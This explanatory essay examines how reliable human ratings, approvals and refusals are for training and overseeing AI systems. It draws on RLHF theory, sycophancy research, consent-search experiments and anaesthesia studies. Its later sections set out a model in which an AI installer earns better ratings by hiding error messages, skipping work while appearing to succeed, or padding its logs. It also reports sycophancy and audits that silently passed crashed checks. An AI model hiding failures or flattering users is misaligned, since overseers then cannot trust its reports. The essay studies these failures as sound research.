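# How reliable human approval, refusal and ratings are for training and overseeing AI systems

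## What a rating, an approval or a refusal can tell a developer

Companies that build AI systems train them to produce what people rate highly, and oversee them by watching what people accept, reject or complain about. Both practices assume that a person's reaction is good evidence of what the system did for that person. It often is, but people can react before they know how things turned out. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to write a difficult message to their partner. The draft is fluent and sounds wise, so they give it a thumbs-up and send it. The next day the partner is hurt, and the sender realises that the message was nothing like what they meant. The developer has a record only of the thumbs-up. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found users who had sent AI-drafted messages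 and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

### Kinds of reaction, and where developers collect them

A rating is a score, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between two outputs, and it comes from a user or a paid rater. Approval is wider: any sign that a person accepts an output or an action, down to a click on "allow". A refusal is a person's no, whether that means a thumbs-down, a rejected edit, a veto or switching the system off. (AI researchers also use the word for a model that declines a request, which is a different matter.)

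Compliance means doing what is asked, willingly or not. Consent is agreement by someone who knows what is at stake and is free to refuse. An employee who clicks "allow" because a deadline is an hour away has complied. A colleague who clicks it after reading and understanding the command, and who could easily have said no, has consented, but the log records the same click for both. Neither term describes the effects of an output or action, meaning what it does to the user or others rather than how it looks to them.

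Paid raters are usually the first to react to a new model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives about $500,000 as an example price for a smaller contract with a data vendor. A rater talks with the model, sees two answers and marks which one is better and by how much. Developers then commonly discard the size of the difference and train only on which answer won. The winning answer can still be wrong, because the rater only judged it better than the other one.

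Once a model is in a product, ordinary users provide the feedback. Chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers and sometimes show two answers side by side. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures, and according to Lambert their developers fine-tune the models on which one the user picks. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code leaves an approval in the log without thinking of it as feedback.

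Developers also use reactions to decide whether to release a model. In an A/B test, they give the new version to a small share of users and compare its results with the old version's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures the company looks at.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, also use permission prompts, which request the user's approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, used to show these prompts by default. On the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, the default is now a mode meant as a safer way to skip them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. As a last resort, a person can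 refuse by turning the system off.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train a model on people's comparisons of answers. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. An early commercial use was InstructGPT, a family of models that followed instructions better than their predecessor, GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced in January 2022 that these had become the default language models for outside programmers.

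The developer first collects comparisons: for each prompt the model generates two or more answers, and a rater picks the best. Next the developer trains a preference model, a separate neural network that predicts which answer people will pick. For every answer it computes a number called the reward. The usual assumption about how rewards relate to choices is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

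Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their rewards, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) with e ≈ 2.718, turns any number t into a probability. In this case t is r(A) − r(B). If the rewards are equal, t is 0 and the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of being picked, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the network until these predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards.

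In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the language model from differing too much from its original version.

This works very well under favourable assumptions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof that, with unlimited comparisons, the choice probabilities fix the value of every course of action up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best behaviour. The proof assumes a rater who sees everything the system did and whose choices follow the formula with their own true valuation in place of r. Lang and colleagues say that real people do not choose this way. When these assumptions fail, r can still predict what raters pick, but it may not measure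 how good the output is.

In 2026, developers use human ratings alongside other training methods. These include AI feedback, in which another model makes the comparisons, examples that models generate from written principles such as Anthropic's constitution, and tasks with an automatic check, such as a maths problem with a known answer. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback nevertheless keeps a central role, though Lambert reports that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The alternatives do not remove the problems with human ratings, because an AI rater trained on human comparisons can carry over their biases, and some tasks, such as writing a message to one's partner, have no automatic check.

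### How much one reaction is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how reliable a reaction is. For an approval, the ratio is how many times more likely approval is when the output is good than when it is bad. For a refusal, it is how many times more likely refusal is when the output is bad. A ratio of 1 means the reaction carries no information about whether the output is good.

A hypothetical rater approves 90% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones. Given 100 of each, the rater approves 90 good outputs and 60 bad ones, so an approval raises the chance that an output is good from 50% to only 60% (90 of 150). The rater refuses 10 good outputs and 40 bad ones, so a refusal raises the chance that an output is bad from 50% to 80% (40 of 50). The likelihood ratios are 90/60 = 1.5 in favor of good for an approval and 40/10 = 4 in favor of bad for a refusal. Multiplying the odds before a reaction by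 its ratio gives the odds after it, so an approval turns even odds that an output is good into 3 to 2, which is 60%.

So this rater's refusal is much stronger evidence than their approval. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that negative constraints are structurally better for training than positive preferences. OpenAI also remarks that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But in the invented case, refusal is stronger evidence only because the rater is lenient. For a strict rater who approves 40% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, the ratios are reversed, at 4 for approval and 1.5 for refusal. Even the lenient rater fails to refuse 60 of the 100 bad outputs.

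The meaning of an approval or refusal also depends on how many outputs are good to begin with. If 90% are good, the lenient rater's approval raises the chance that an output is good only to 93%, and a refusal means only a 31% chance that it is bad, so most refusals would fall on good outputs. For the same reason, a developer cannot judge how reliable approvals are from the approval rate alone. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which could happen because users check carefully and most commands are harmless, or because users click without reading.

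### When a reaction is reliable

To know the likelihood ratio, a developer needs to find out separately which outputs were good, and usually nobody has done so. It is easier to judge whether the circumstances favour a high ratio, and five conditions matter most.

1. The person can see the effects. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the assets are growing when they are not. The client is happy with the assurance, and the money does not come into it.
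2. The person can judge the effects. Someone may have a thousand lines of code in front of them and no idea whether it works. Raters are also open to irrelevant features of an answer. Lambert names length, formatting and the way an answer begins.
3. The person can object at little cost. If a no means a quarrel, a missed deadline or yet another interruption, a yes may be mere compliance. With permission prompts, Anthropic describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.
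4. The person reacts after the effects have arrived. The thumbs-up for the message to the partner came a day too early. Sharma and colleagues point out that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. A hindsight rating, which a person gives after learning how things turned out, avoids this, but the developer has to wait for it and has to find the person again.
5. The system has not influenced the person who judges it. A chatbot may have spent an hour praising a user's business plan before that user rates it. Lambert passes on a question from the AI researcher John Schulman: should the person who wrote the prompt also be the one who compares the answers? A stranger to the conversation has no opinion in it to defend.

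A developer who combines thousands of people's reactions also needs the people who react to resemble those who don't. A user who gives up on a service in disgust may never click thumbs-down, and the ratings then come from those who stayed. The group of users giving feedback can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues could not rule out that such a change partly caused a trend in their feedback data.

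### Why training on a rating can weaken it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower definition that is easier to measure, in which the model endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied in the framing of a question. If the model makes the same mistake when the user has shown no opinion, the mistake is due to ignorance, not sycophancy.

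Their analysis explains how a mild taste for agreement among raters can turn into a strong habit in the model. If the optimisation step of RLHF works perfectly, its result has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", r is the reward as before, and β is the strength of the optimisation, which increases as the developer loosens the penalty for drifting from the starting model. As an invented example, suppose that a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time and corrects it half the time, and that agreeing answers have a reward 1 higher than correcting ones. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 73% of the time, about as often as raters would choose the agreeing answer. With β = 3, it agrees 95% of the time, more often than raters would choose that answer. A model that started out agreeing 1% of the time would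 agree about 3% of the time with β = 1 and 17% with β = 3.

In this account, optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating one. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward gaps favouring agreement were common, and that they shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

Training can also reduce the likelihood ratio to 1. Suppose the lenient rater's 60% approval rate for bad outputs is an average. Half of the bad outputs are plainly bad, and the rater approves 30% of them. The other half look fine, and the rater approves 90% of those, the same rate as for good outputs. Training on this rater's approvals removes the plainly bad outputs and leaves the ones that look fine. The rater then approves 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1, although the rater judges exactly as before. The system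 may well be better, since half of its bad outputs are gone. But the developer can no longer use approvals or refusals to find the rest, and further training on the rater's decisions will not favor good outputs over ones that only look good. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* concludes that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because the fault lies in asking raters which response is better. More data of the same kind would indeed reproduce the bias, but a developer could still limit it within RLHF. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from raising sycophancy above its starting level and otherwise changes the result of training as little as possible. To apply it, though, the developer needs to know which of the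 users' beliefs are false, and the ratings do not contain that information.

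## Agreement to a phone search and stillness under anaesthesia

Developers rarely have independent evidence of how reliable a person's approval is, but psychologists and anaesthetists have collected some in two settings outside AI. Both are relevant to the condition that a person can object easily. The psychologists studied people who could have said no but found it hard, while the anaesthetists studied patients who could not object at all because a drug had paralysed them.

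### Handing over an unlocked phone

In the United States, police need no warrant or particular suspicion to search someone who consents, and consent accounts for over 90% of warrantless searches. If a defendant disputes the search, a judge has to decide whether the consent was voluntary, often by asking whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested how well outsiders can answer that question.

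In a laboratory experiment, researchers assigned 203 students at random to two groups. An experimenter asked each of the 103 students in one group to unlock their phone and hand it over, so that the experimenter could take it out of the room "to check for some things". The experimenters were undergraduates in ordinary clothes, and they accepted the first refusal. The other 100 students, the forecasters, sat in the same laboratory but only read about the request. They judged whether a reasonable person would agree to it and whether they would agree themselves.

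Of the 103 people asked to hand over their phones, 100 did. Only 14% of forecasters thought a reasonable person would do so, and 28% said they would themselves. Forecasters also overestimated how free people would feel to refuse, though by much less. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated a reasonable person's freedom to refuse at 4.1, while the people who had faced the request rated their own at 3.3.

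People showed little outward reluctance. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 handed over their phones without hesitating, and only two of the 103 voiced any unease or objection.

The result holds for other searches and other people. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked people to let an experimenter read the search history on their phones. Of those asked, 92% agreed, but only 27% of forecasters said they would. The gap appeared again with bag searches and in a more representative sample. In one of these studies, about 95% of people complied, but forecasters guessed 44% on average (Greco 2024, *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent*). Even people who had faced the request guessed only 67%. Paying for accurate predictions did not close the gap.

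The results are similar in real police stops. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles officers asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and 16,225 agreed. Sommers and Bohns offered 99 people a dollar each for guessing almost exactly how many had agreed, and the average guess was 65% of drivers.

### Did they want to agree?

The experiments leave little doubt that outsiders predict compliance badly, but it is harder to establish whether the people who complied were unwilling. Bohns says without qualification in Greco's article that "people are going against their preferences", but Sommers and Bohns conceded in 2019 that their design cannot show whose answer reflects what people want. Perhaps the forecasters were wrong about themselves, and people mind a stranger looking through their phone less than they think. Participants may also have trusted a university laboratory not to harm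 them, but that can't explain the whole gap, since the forecasters were in the same laboratory.

Sommers and Bohns think psychological pressure is the more likely explanation, partly because 17 of the people who handed over their phones in a second experiment said afterwards that a reasonable person would have refused. Phone owners also accept considerable inconvenience to protect their privacy. In one survey, 71% of smartphone users locked their screens.

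If they are right, a yes in this experiment carried almost no information about whether the person was willing. Suppose the forecasters' answers about themselves give the true share of willing people, and every willing person agrees. Then about 28 of the 103 people were willing and 75 were not. All three refusals came from the 75, so the other 72, or 96% of the unwilling, agreed anyway. The likelihood ratio of a yes is therefore 100/96, or about 1.04, and a yes raises the chance that the person was willing from 27% to 28%. On the same assumptions, a no would establish that the person was unwilling, but only three people refused.

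### Telling people that they may refuse

One possible remedy is to tell people that they can refuse. In Sommers and Bohns's second experiment, half of the participants were told, along with the request, that they could say no and that this would not affect their payment. Most people still complied, 83% with the notice compared with 90% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with only about fifty people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a real fall of as much as 20 percentage points. It is therefore weak evidence that the notice has no effect.

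People understood the notice. Of those who heard or read it, 81% believed they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of the rest. But the notice did not make the people who faced the request feel significantly freer. Sommers and Bohns conclude that the reason for complying is "social, not informational". Refusing a direct request suggests that something is wrong with it or with the person making it, and most people will put up with a lot to avoid that embarrassment. In earlier experiments by Bohns and colleagues, people complied less with requests made by email or flyer than with those made face to face.

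Two other explanations remain open. Participants may have deferred to the experimenter's authority, though a fellow student in street clothes has little, or they may have complied without thinking. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, people at a photocopier let a stranger jump the queue as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one. In the 2024 studies, according to Greco, people who faced the request reported more mindlessness than forecasters had expected. The phone experiments do not separate these causes, and more than one may have contributed.

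Oddly, more forecasters said they would hand over their phones with the notice (30%) than without it (12%), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sommers and Bohns suggest that a friendly reminder of one's rights makes an intrusive request look more acceptable to someone who only imagines it. If so, a notice could reassure people who judge a procedure without much helping those who go through it.

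Some American states have tried informing drivers of their rights before police ask to search their cars. When Ohio began requiring officers to tell drivers they were free to go before asking, the rate of consent did not fall. Some drivers told a researcher that they had expected a search whatever they answered. New Jersey's supreme court ruled in 1975 that consent is valid only if people know they can refuse, and police there adopted written consent forms. A generation later, 95% of drivers still agreed. In 2002 the court went further and barred officers from asking for consent during traffic stops unless they had specific grounds for suspicion.

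### Giving people the words for a no

If embarrassment keeps people from refusing, giving them a polite way to refuse might help. Later experiments tested this with the same phone request. All participants heard that they could refuse without losing payment, and half also heard that they could say "I'd rather not" if they wanted to refuse.

In the first of these experiments, with 174 students, those offered the words rated their freedom to refuse at 4.7 out of 7, against 4.3 for the others. A repeat with 323 people and a slightly longer script gave 4.8 against 4.5. Compliance was also lower with the words, at 70% against 80% in the first experiment and 78% against 83% in the second, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance even when the results were pooled. A pilot with 38 people had found a far larger drop, from 95% to 58%, which the bigger experiment did not reproduce.

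So the wording makes people feel somewhat freer and may lead a few more of them to refuse. The researchers point out that a charity might welcome a request that feels freer and brings in just as many donations. That result would be mixed for someone trying to learn from the answers, because a yes becomes better evidence of willingness only if more of the unwilling say no or the new wording makes some of them willing.

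### Patients who cannot move

For many operations, an anaesthetist gives the patient one drug to cause unconsciousness and another, a muscle relaxant, to stop movement. The relaxant makes it easier to slide a breathing tube into the windpipe (intubation), but it does not make the patient unconscious. If the anaesthetic is too weak, the patient may hear voices and feel pain while lying as still as someone who feels nothing. Anaesthetists call this connected consciousness, meaning experience of the outside world while the patient is supposed to be anaesthetised.

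The isolated forearm technique, which dates from the 1970s, gives such a patient a way to answer. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Before injecting the relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm until it shuts off the blood supply, so the drug paralyses the rest of the body but does not reach that forearm. Someone then tells the patient to squeeze their hand, and to squeeze again if there is pain.

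Sanders, Gaskell, Raz and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, used the technique on 260 adults at six sites during routine practice. Twelve (4.6%) responded to the command after intubation, and five of the twelve signalled pain. A later study by Richard Lennertz and colleagues covered 338 patients aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals in six countries. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports that 11% of these patients responded and about half of those indicated pain. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously until intubation were less likely to respond.

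Lennertz's team tested patients after intubation and before surgery began, so the 11% does not measure how often patients respond during surgery. The best available figure for surgery comes from Linassi and colleagues, who pooled older studies and found that 208 of 666 patients (31%) responded at some point between ten minutes after the start of anaesthesia and the end of the operation. But the studies were mostly of low quality, and nearly half of the drug combinations in the full review amounted to light anaesthesia. Results also ranged from none of 68 patients in one study to all 12 in another, so the average is a poor guide to how likely a patient in a hospital today is to respond.

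Whatever the true rate, stillness does not help identify which patients are conscious. A fully paralysed patient is certain to lie still whether conscious or not, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. If 5% of such patients are conscious, then 5% of the calm-looking ones are too, and watching them for longer won't change that. A few people did refuse the phone request, and their refusals were informative, but a fully paralysed patient has no way to object.

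Involuntary signs can still be informative. Sanders and colleagues noted signs of an active stress response in half of the patients who responded and in 2.4% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 21. But because so few patients responded, there were roughly six patients with these signs in each group. Only about half of the patients with the signs had therefore responded, and half of the responders did not show them.

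### Asking afterwards

Patients who squeeze a hand during surgery to report pain, but later remember nothing, will truthfully say that all went well if asked once they wake up. Sanders and colleagues questioned 253 patients afterwards, and none recalled anything from the operation. In Lennertz's study, one patient remembered the surgery, but nobody remembered the commands.

Routine reports of awareness are much rarer than responses to command. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) cites a British national audit that put accidental awareness at 1 in 8,000 anaesthetics with a muscle relaxant and 1 in 136,000 without one. Some of the aware patients who had been given a relaxant suffered lasting psychological harm, and they had found the paralysis more distressing than the pain. The audit's rate is based on reports of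 awareness and the 5% to 11% in the forearm studies on responses to command, so the two are compatible. A forgotten episode may well do less damage than a remembered one, but a hospital that counted only complaints would not know how often patients had been in pain.

This limits how useful hindsight ratings are. Delaying a rating makes it more reliable when an effect appears later, such as a hurt partner or lost money, but less reliable when the person could have reported the effect at the time and has since forgotten it.

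### Does a squeeze prove consciousness?

Anaesthetists disagree about what the responses mean. Pandit points out that patients with a free forearm hardly ever use it to raise the alarm. They lie still until someone gives a command, and then they obey. By contrast, patients given no relaxant may jerk or grimace during surgery under light anaesthesia, but none of the 300 such patients in two studies responded to a command. Pandit suggests that paralysis itself rouses the brain, because attempts to move produce no movement, and he avoids calling the response to command a sign of consciousness.

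Some evidence, from small numbers of patients, suggests that the response to the command is at least more than a reflex. Lennertz's team also read patients nonsense statements. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, while four did the opposite. An answer to a second question, about pain, is also hard to explain as a reflex.

Researchers also disagree about what a lack of response means. Pandit regards a patient who does not respond to repeated commands as reliably anaesthetised. Linassi and colleagues warn that a patient may hear the command but have a forearm too weak to squeeze. Brain monitors cannot resolve this either. One common device converts the brain's electrical activity into a number, which anaesthetists usually aim to keep between 40 and 60 during surgery. In an experiment on fully awake volunteers who had received only a muscle relaxant, the number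 fell as low as 44. One possible reason, which Pandit mentions, is that part of the electrical signal comes from muscle tone. If so, the drug that stops a patient from showing distress may also distort the monitor's reading.

### Users of software

The 97% compliance rate should not be applied to requests made by software. Users of Claude Code also approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, but no one is asking them in person. People comply less with requests made by email or flyer than in person, so embarrassment about refusing should matter less on a screen. A chatbot that talks like a friend might restore some of that embarrassment, but the phone experiments can't show whether it would, because a human made every request.

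Refusing can also take effort, even when it causes no embarrassment. In *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that randomly varied the design of cookie banners, the notices that ask for permission to collect data. With a plain design, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time. The manipulative design that was most effective at getting people to share data hid the other options behind one more click. An acceptance rate therefore depends partly on how the developer designed the banner.

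The forecasters' mistake probably does carry over, at least as a warning. Like the forecasters, a designer who imagines how users will react to a request is likely to overestimate how readily they will object. Telling users in a line of text that they can opt out may do more to convince the designer that users are free to refuse than to help them refuse.

Software users can usually close the program, so they are rarely as helpless as a patient given a muscle relaxant. But if they cannot see that something has gone wrong, a developer can learn no more from their silence than a surgeon can from a paralysed patient's stillness. Adding a feedback button may not be enough, because almost all the patients who responded in the forearm studies did so only when someone asked, even though they had a hand free.

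## An installer that hides its error messages

AI developers reward a system for output that people like. If people see only part of what the system does, training can improve that part at the expense of the rest. Lang and colleagues studied this problem with a mathematical model. In their main example, an AI agent installs software by typing commands on a user's computer, and the rater sees only the log, which is the text those commands print.

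A log without error messages can mean that a command succeeded quietly, that the agent never ran it, or that it failed and the agent suppressed the message. Errors can also go unreported when nobody is hiding them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system in everyday use whose audit printed "all invariants hold" because it did not count checks that had crashed. In a later incident, 67 checks ran no code for months and passed every time. Missing error messages can also mislead the agent itself. In a case from *Failure as a Process* (2026), a coding agent's command to enter a project folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked, started building a website in the wrong folder and saw the first error message 21 steps later.

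### What the rater sees

The agent in the model first installs the drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. If it adds `2>/dev/null` to the installation command, the computer discards any error messages.

Each event has a value to the user: 1 for installing the drivers, 10 for installing CUDA, −5 for a CUDA installation that visibly fails, and −5 − h for one that fails with the error hidden. The number h is how much more the user minds a hidden failure than a visible one. The true return, G, is the sum of the values of the events that occur.

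| What happened after the drivers were in place | True return G | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | 1 | Drivers only |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −4 − h | Drivers only |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | Drivers, then an error |
| CUDA succeeded | 11 | Drivers and CUDA |

If the log shows only the drivers, the rater has to guess whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Call the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure p_hide. The return the rater expects is then

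(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−4 − h) = 1 − p_hide × (5 + h)

In general, the rater has a belief B, which assigns a probability to every course of events that could lie behind a log. The return the rater expects is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here s is what actually happened, O(s) is the log it produced, and the sum runs over every course of events s′ that the rater considers possible. In the model, the rater chooses between two logs using the sigmoid formula from the first section, with these expected returns as the rewards. If a developer assumes that raters see everything, the resulting preference model will therefore predict G_obs instead of G, no matter how many comparisons the raters make.

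A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. J is the average true return of a policy, and J_obs is its average return as the rater sees it. The user wants a policy with a high J, but RLHF selects the one with the highest J_obs.

### When hiding an error stops paying

Suppose that the CUDA installation has failed. With the error message in the log, the rater puts the return at −4. Without the message, the rater puts it at 1 − p_hide × (5 + h). Hiding the error therefore earns a better rating whenever

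1 − p_hide × (5 + h) > −4, or p_hide < 5/(5 + h)

If h is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who thinks that a hidden failure is four times as likely as a harmless stop (p_hide = 80%) still rewards hiding, because the error message would prove that the installation failed, and without it there is some chance that nothing went wrong. The threshold falls to 50% if h is 5 and to 20% if h is 20, so moderate suspicion stops a rater from rewarding hiding only when users mind hidden failures very much.

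The next table compares three policies when the installation succeeds half the time, p_hide is 50% and h is 1.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value J | Value to the rater J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, although the user would be better off with the one that shows them. If p_hide rises above 83%, RLHF selects the policy that shows them.

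But suspicion doesn't always help. If CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers, but no value of p_hide will make RLHF select that policy. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while trying CUDA with errors hidden produces either that log or a confirmed success, so it always looks better to the rater. RLHF therefore selects an agent that hides its failures if the rater is trusting, or one that openly tries an installation that will probably fail if the rater is suspicious.

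### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure a rater's mistakes with two quantities:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At most one of them is above zero for any course of events. Averaging them over everything that happens under a policy π gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π).

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if the rater overestimates it more (a higher Ē⁺) and rates it higher (a higher J_obs). The installer that hides errors is an example. Its J_obs is 4.5 and its J is 3, so the rater overestimates it by 1.5 on average, while judging the open installer correctly. "Deceptive" here means that the agent systematically causes false beliefs that help it get good ratings, whether or not it intends to deceive.

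Overjustification is the opposite problem. The policy has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference policy but also a lower J, so it corrects an unfairly low opinion by giving up more than the correction is worth. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how much work they did last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The installer has this problem when CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and p_hide is 90%. Stopping is best, with a true value of 1, but the suspicious rater values it at −4.4. An open attempt, which leaves any error message visible, has a true value of −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, which will probably fail but will produce an error message showing that the agent is not hiding anything.

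Their Theorem 4.5 states that RLHF can go wrong in the model only in these two ways, provided the same events always produce the same log. If a policy π_obs looks best to the rater but is not, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy π* that is truly best but does not look best.

The proof is short. For any course of events, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, so for any policy

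Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

By assumption, π_obs has the higher J_obs and the lower J. The right-hand side is therefore larger for π_obs than for π*, and so is the left-hand side. Rearranging gives

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, the rater overestimates π_obs more than π*, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, the rater underestimates π_obs less than π*, which is overjustification.

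The theorem is nearly true by definition, because a worse policy can look better only if the rater's errors favour it. It does not show how often this happens or how much harm it does. Overestimation also does not prove that training chose badly, since Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the rater overestimates the best available policy. The installation examples are more informative because they show that an ordinary degree of trust or suspicion can be enough to cause either failure.

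### How suspicion produces a long log

In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, if it chooses, NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer prints only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can add the option `--verbose`, which makes the installer print a long report that the user would rather not see. A successful installation of NumPy is worth 5 without the long report and 4 with it, and a failed attempt is worth −1.

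If the installation succeeds half the time, a quiet attempt has a true value of 2 on average, a verbose attempt 1.5 and skipping NumPy 0, so the agent should install it quietly. Let p_default be the probability that the rater assigns to a quiet success after seeing a log that mentions only Python. The rater then values skipping at 5 × p_default and a verbose attempt at its true value of 1.5. To the rater, skipping looks better than a verbose attempt if p_default is above 30% and worse if it is below.

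So a suspicious rater trains the agent to write needlessly long logs, and a trusting one trains it to skip the work and take credit for it. Neither trains it to make the quiet attempt, because a success looks the same as skipping and a failure leaves an error in the log. Suspicion does less harm in this example, since the long log lowers the user's payoff by 0.5 on average and the missing library lowers it by 2.

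A cleverer way of rating cannot always avoid the problem. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between three actions in which no pattern of ratings leads RLHF to select the best one. The best action usually produces the same visible result as the second best, but occasionally produces the visible result of the third. If the rater prefers the first result, RLHF selects the second-best action, because it always produces that result. If the rater prefers the other result, RLHF selects the third action.

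### Modelling what the rater believed

The developer can do better by accounting for what the rater believes the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to have grasped it. A developer who knew that the raters believed this could count their approval in favour of grasping instead of hovering.

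For the installer, the developer looks for event values that predict the rater's choices once B has averaged them over the possible explanations of each log. Suppose p_default is 10% in the NumPy example. The ratings show that a log mentioning only Python is worth 0.5 more to the rater than Python alone. Since the rater gave quiet success a probability of 10%, its value must be 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is correct. The developer can find the value of Python alone by comparing logs of NumPy failures with and without Python.

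The method does not always give a unique answer. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent added the instruction to discard errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the ratings determine only that their average value is 10. Both could be worth 10, or success could be worth −80 without the instruction and 100 with it. The ratings would be the same, but an agent trained on the second pair of values would hide errors.

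Theorem 5.2 describes everything that the ratings leave open. A return function G̃ (another way of valuing each course of events) fits the ratings exactly as well as the true G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ ∈ ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c doesn't affect which policy is best, because it shifts every return by the same amount. G′ must be in ker B, which means that it averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible log. It must also be in im Γ, which means that, like G, it is a sum of the values of individual situations. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If this set contains only zero, as in the NumPy example, the ratings determine the best policy. Otherwise, even unlimited comparisons cannot determine it, and choosing the wrong return function among those that fit the ratings can lead to a worse result than ordinary RLHF.

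They tested the method on both examples with a simulated rater and h = 1.

| Example | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | p_hide = 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors | Show errors |
| CUDA | 10% | p_hide = 90% | Tries openly | Stops after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy | 50% | p_default = 90% | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
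| NumPy | 50% | p_default = 10% | Verbose log | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while modelling the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the ambiguity remained, so the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. The experiment also gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, so it checks the mathematics but gives little evidence about how the method would work with people.

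### How far the assumptions hold

Theorem 4.5, unlike the ambiguity theorem, assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Random noise can be less harmful than systematic hiding, because it is harder to learn about outcomes that always look the same. In one example, each of two outcomes looks like the other a third of the time, but a developer who knows these error rates can still recover the true values from the ratings.

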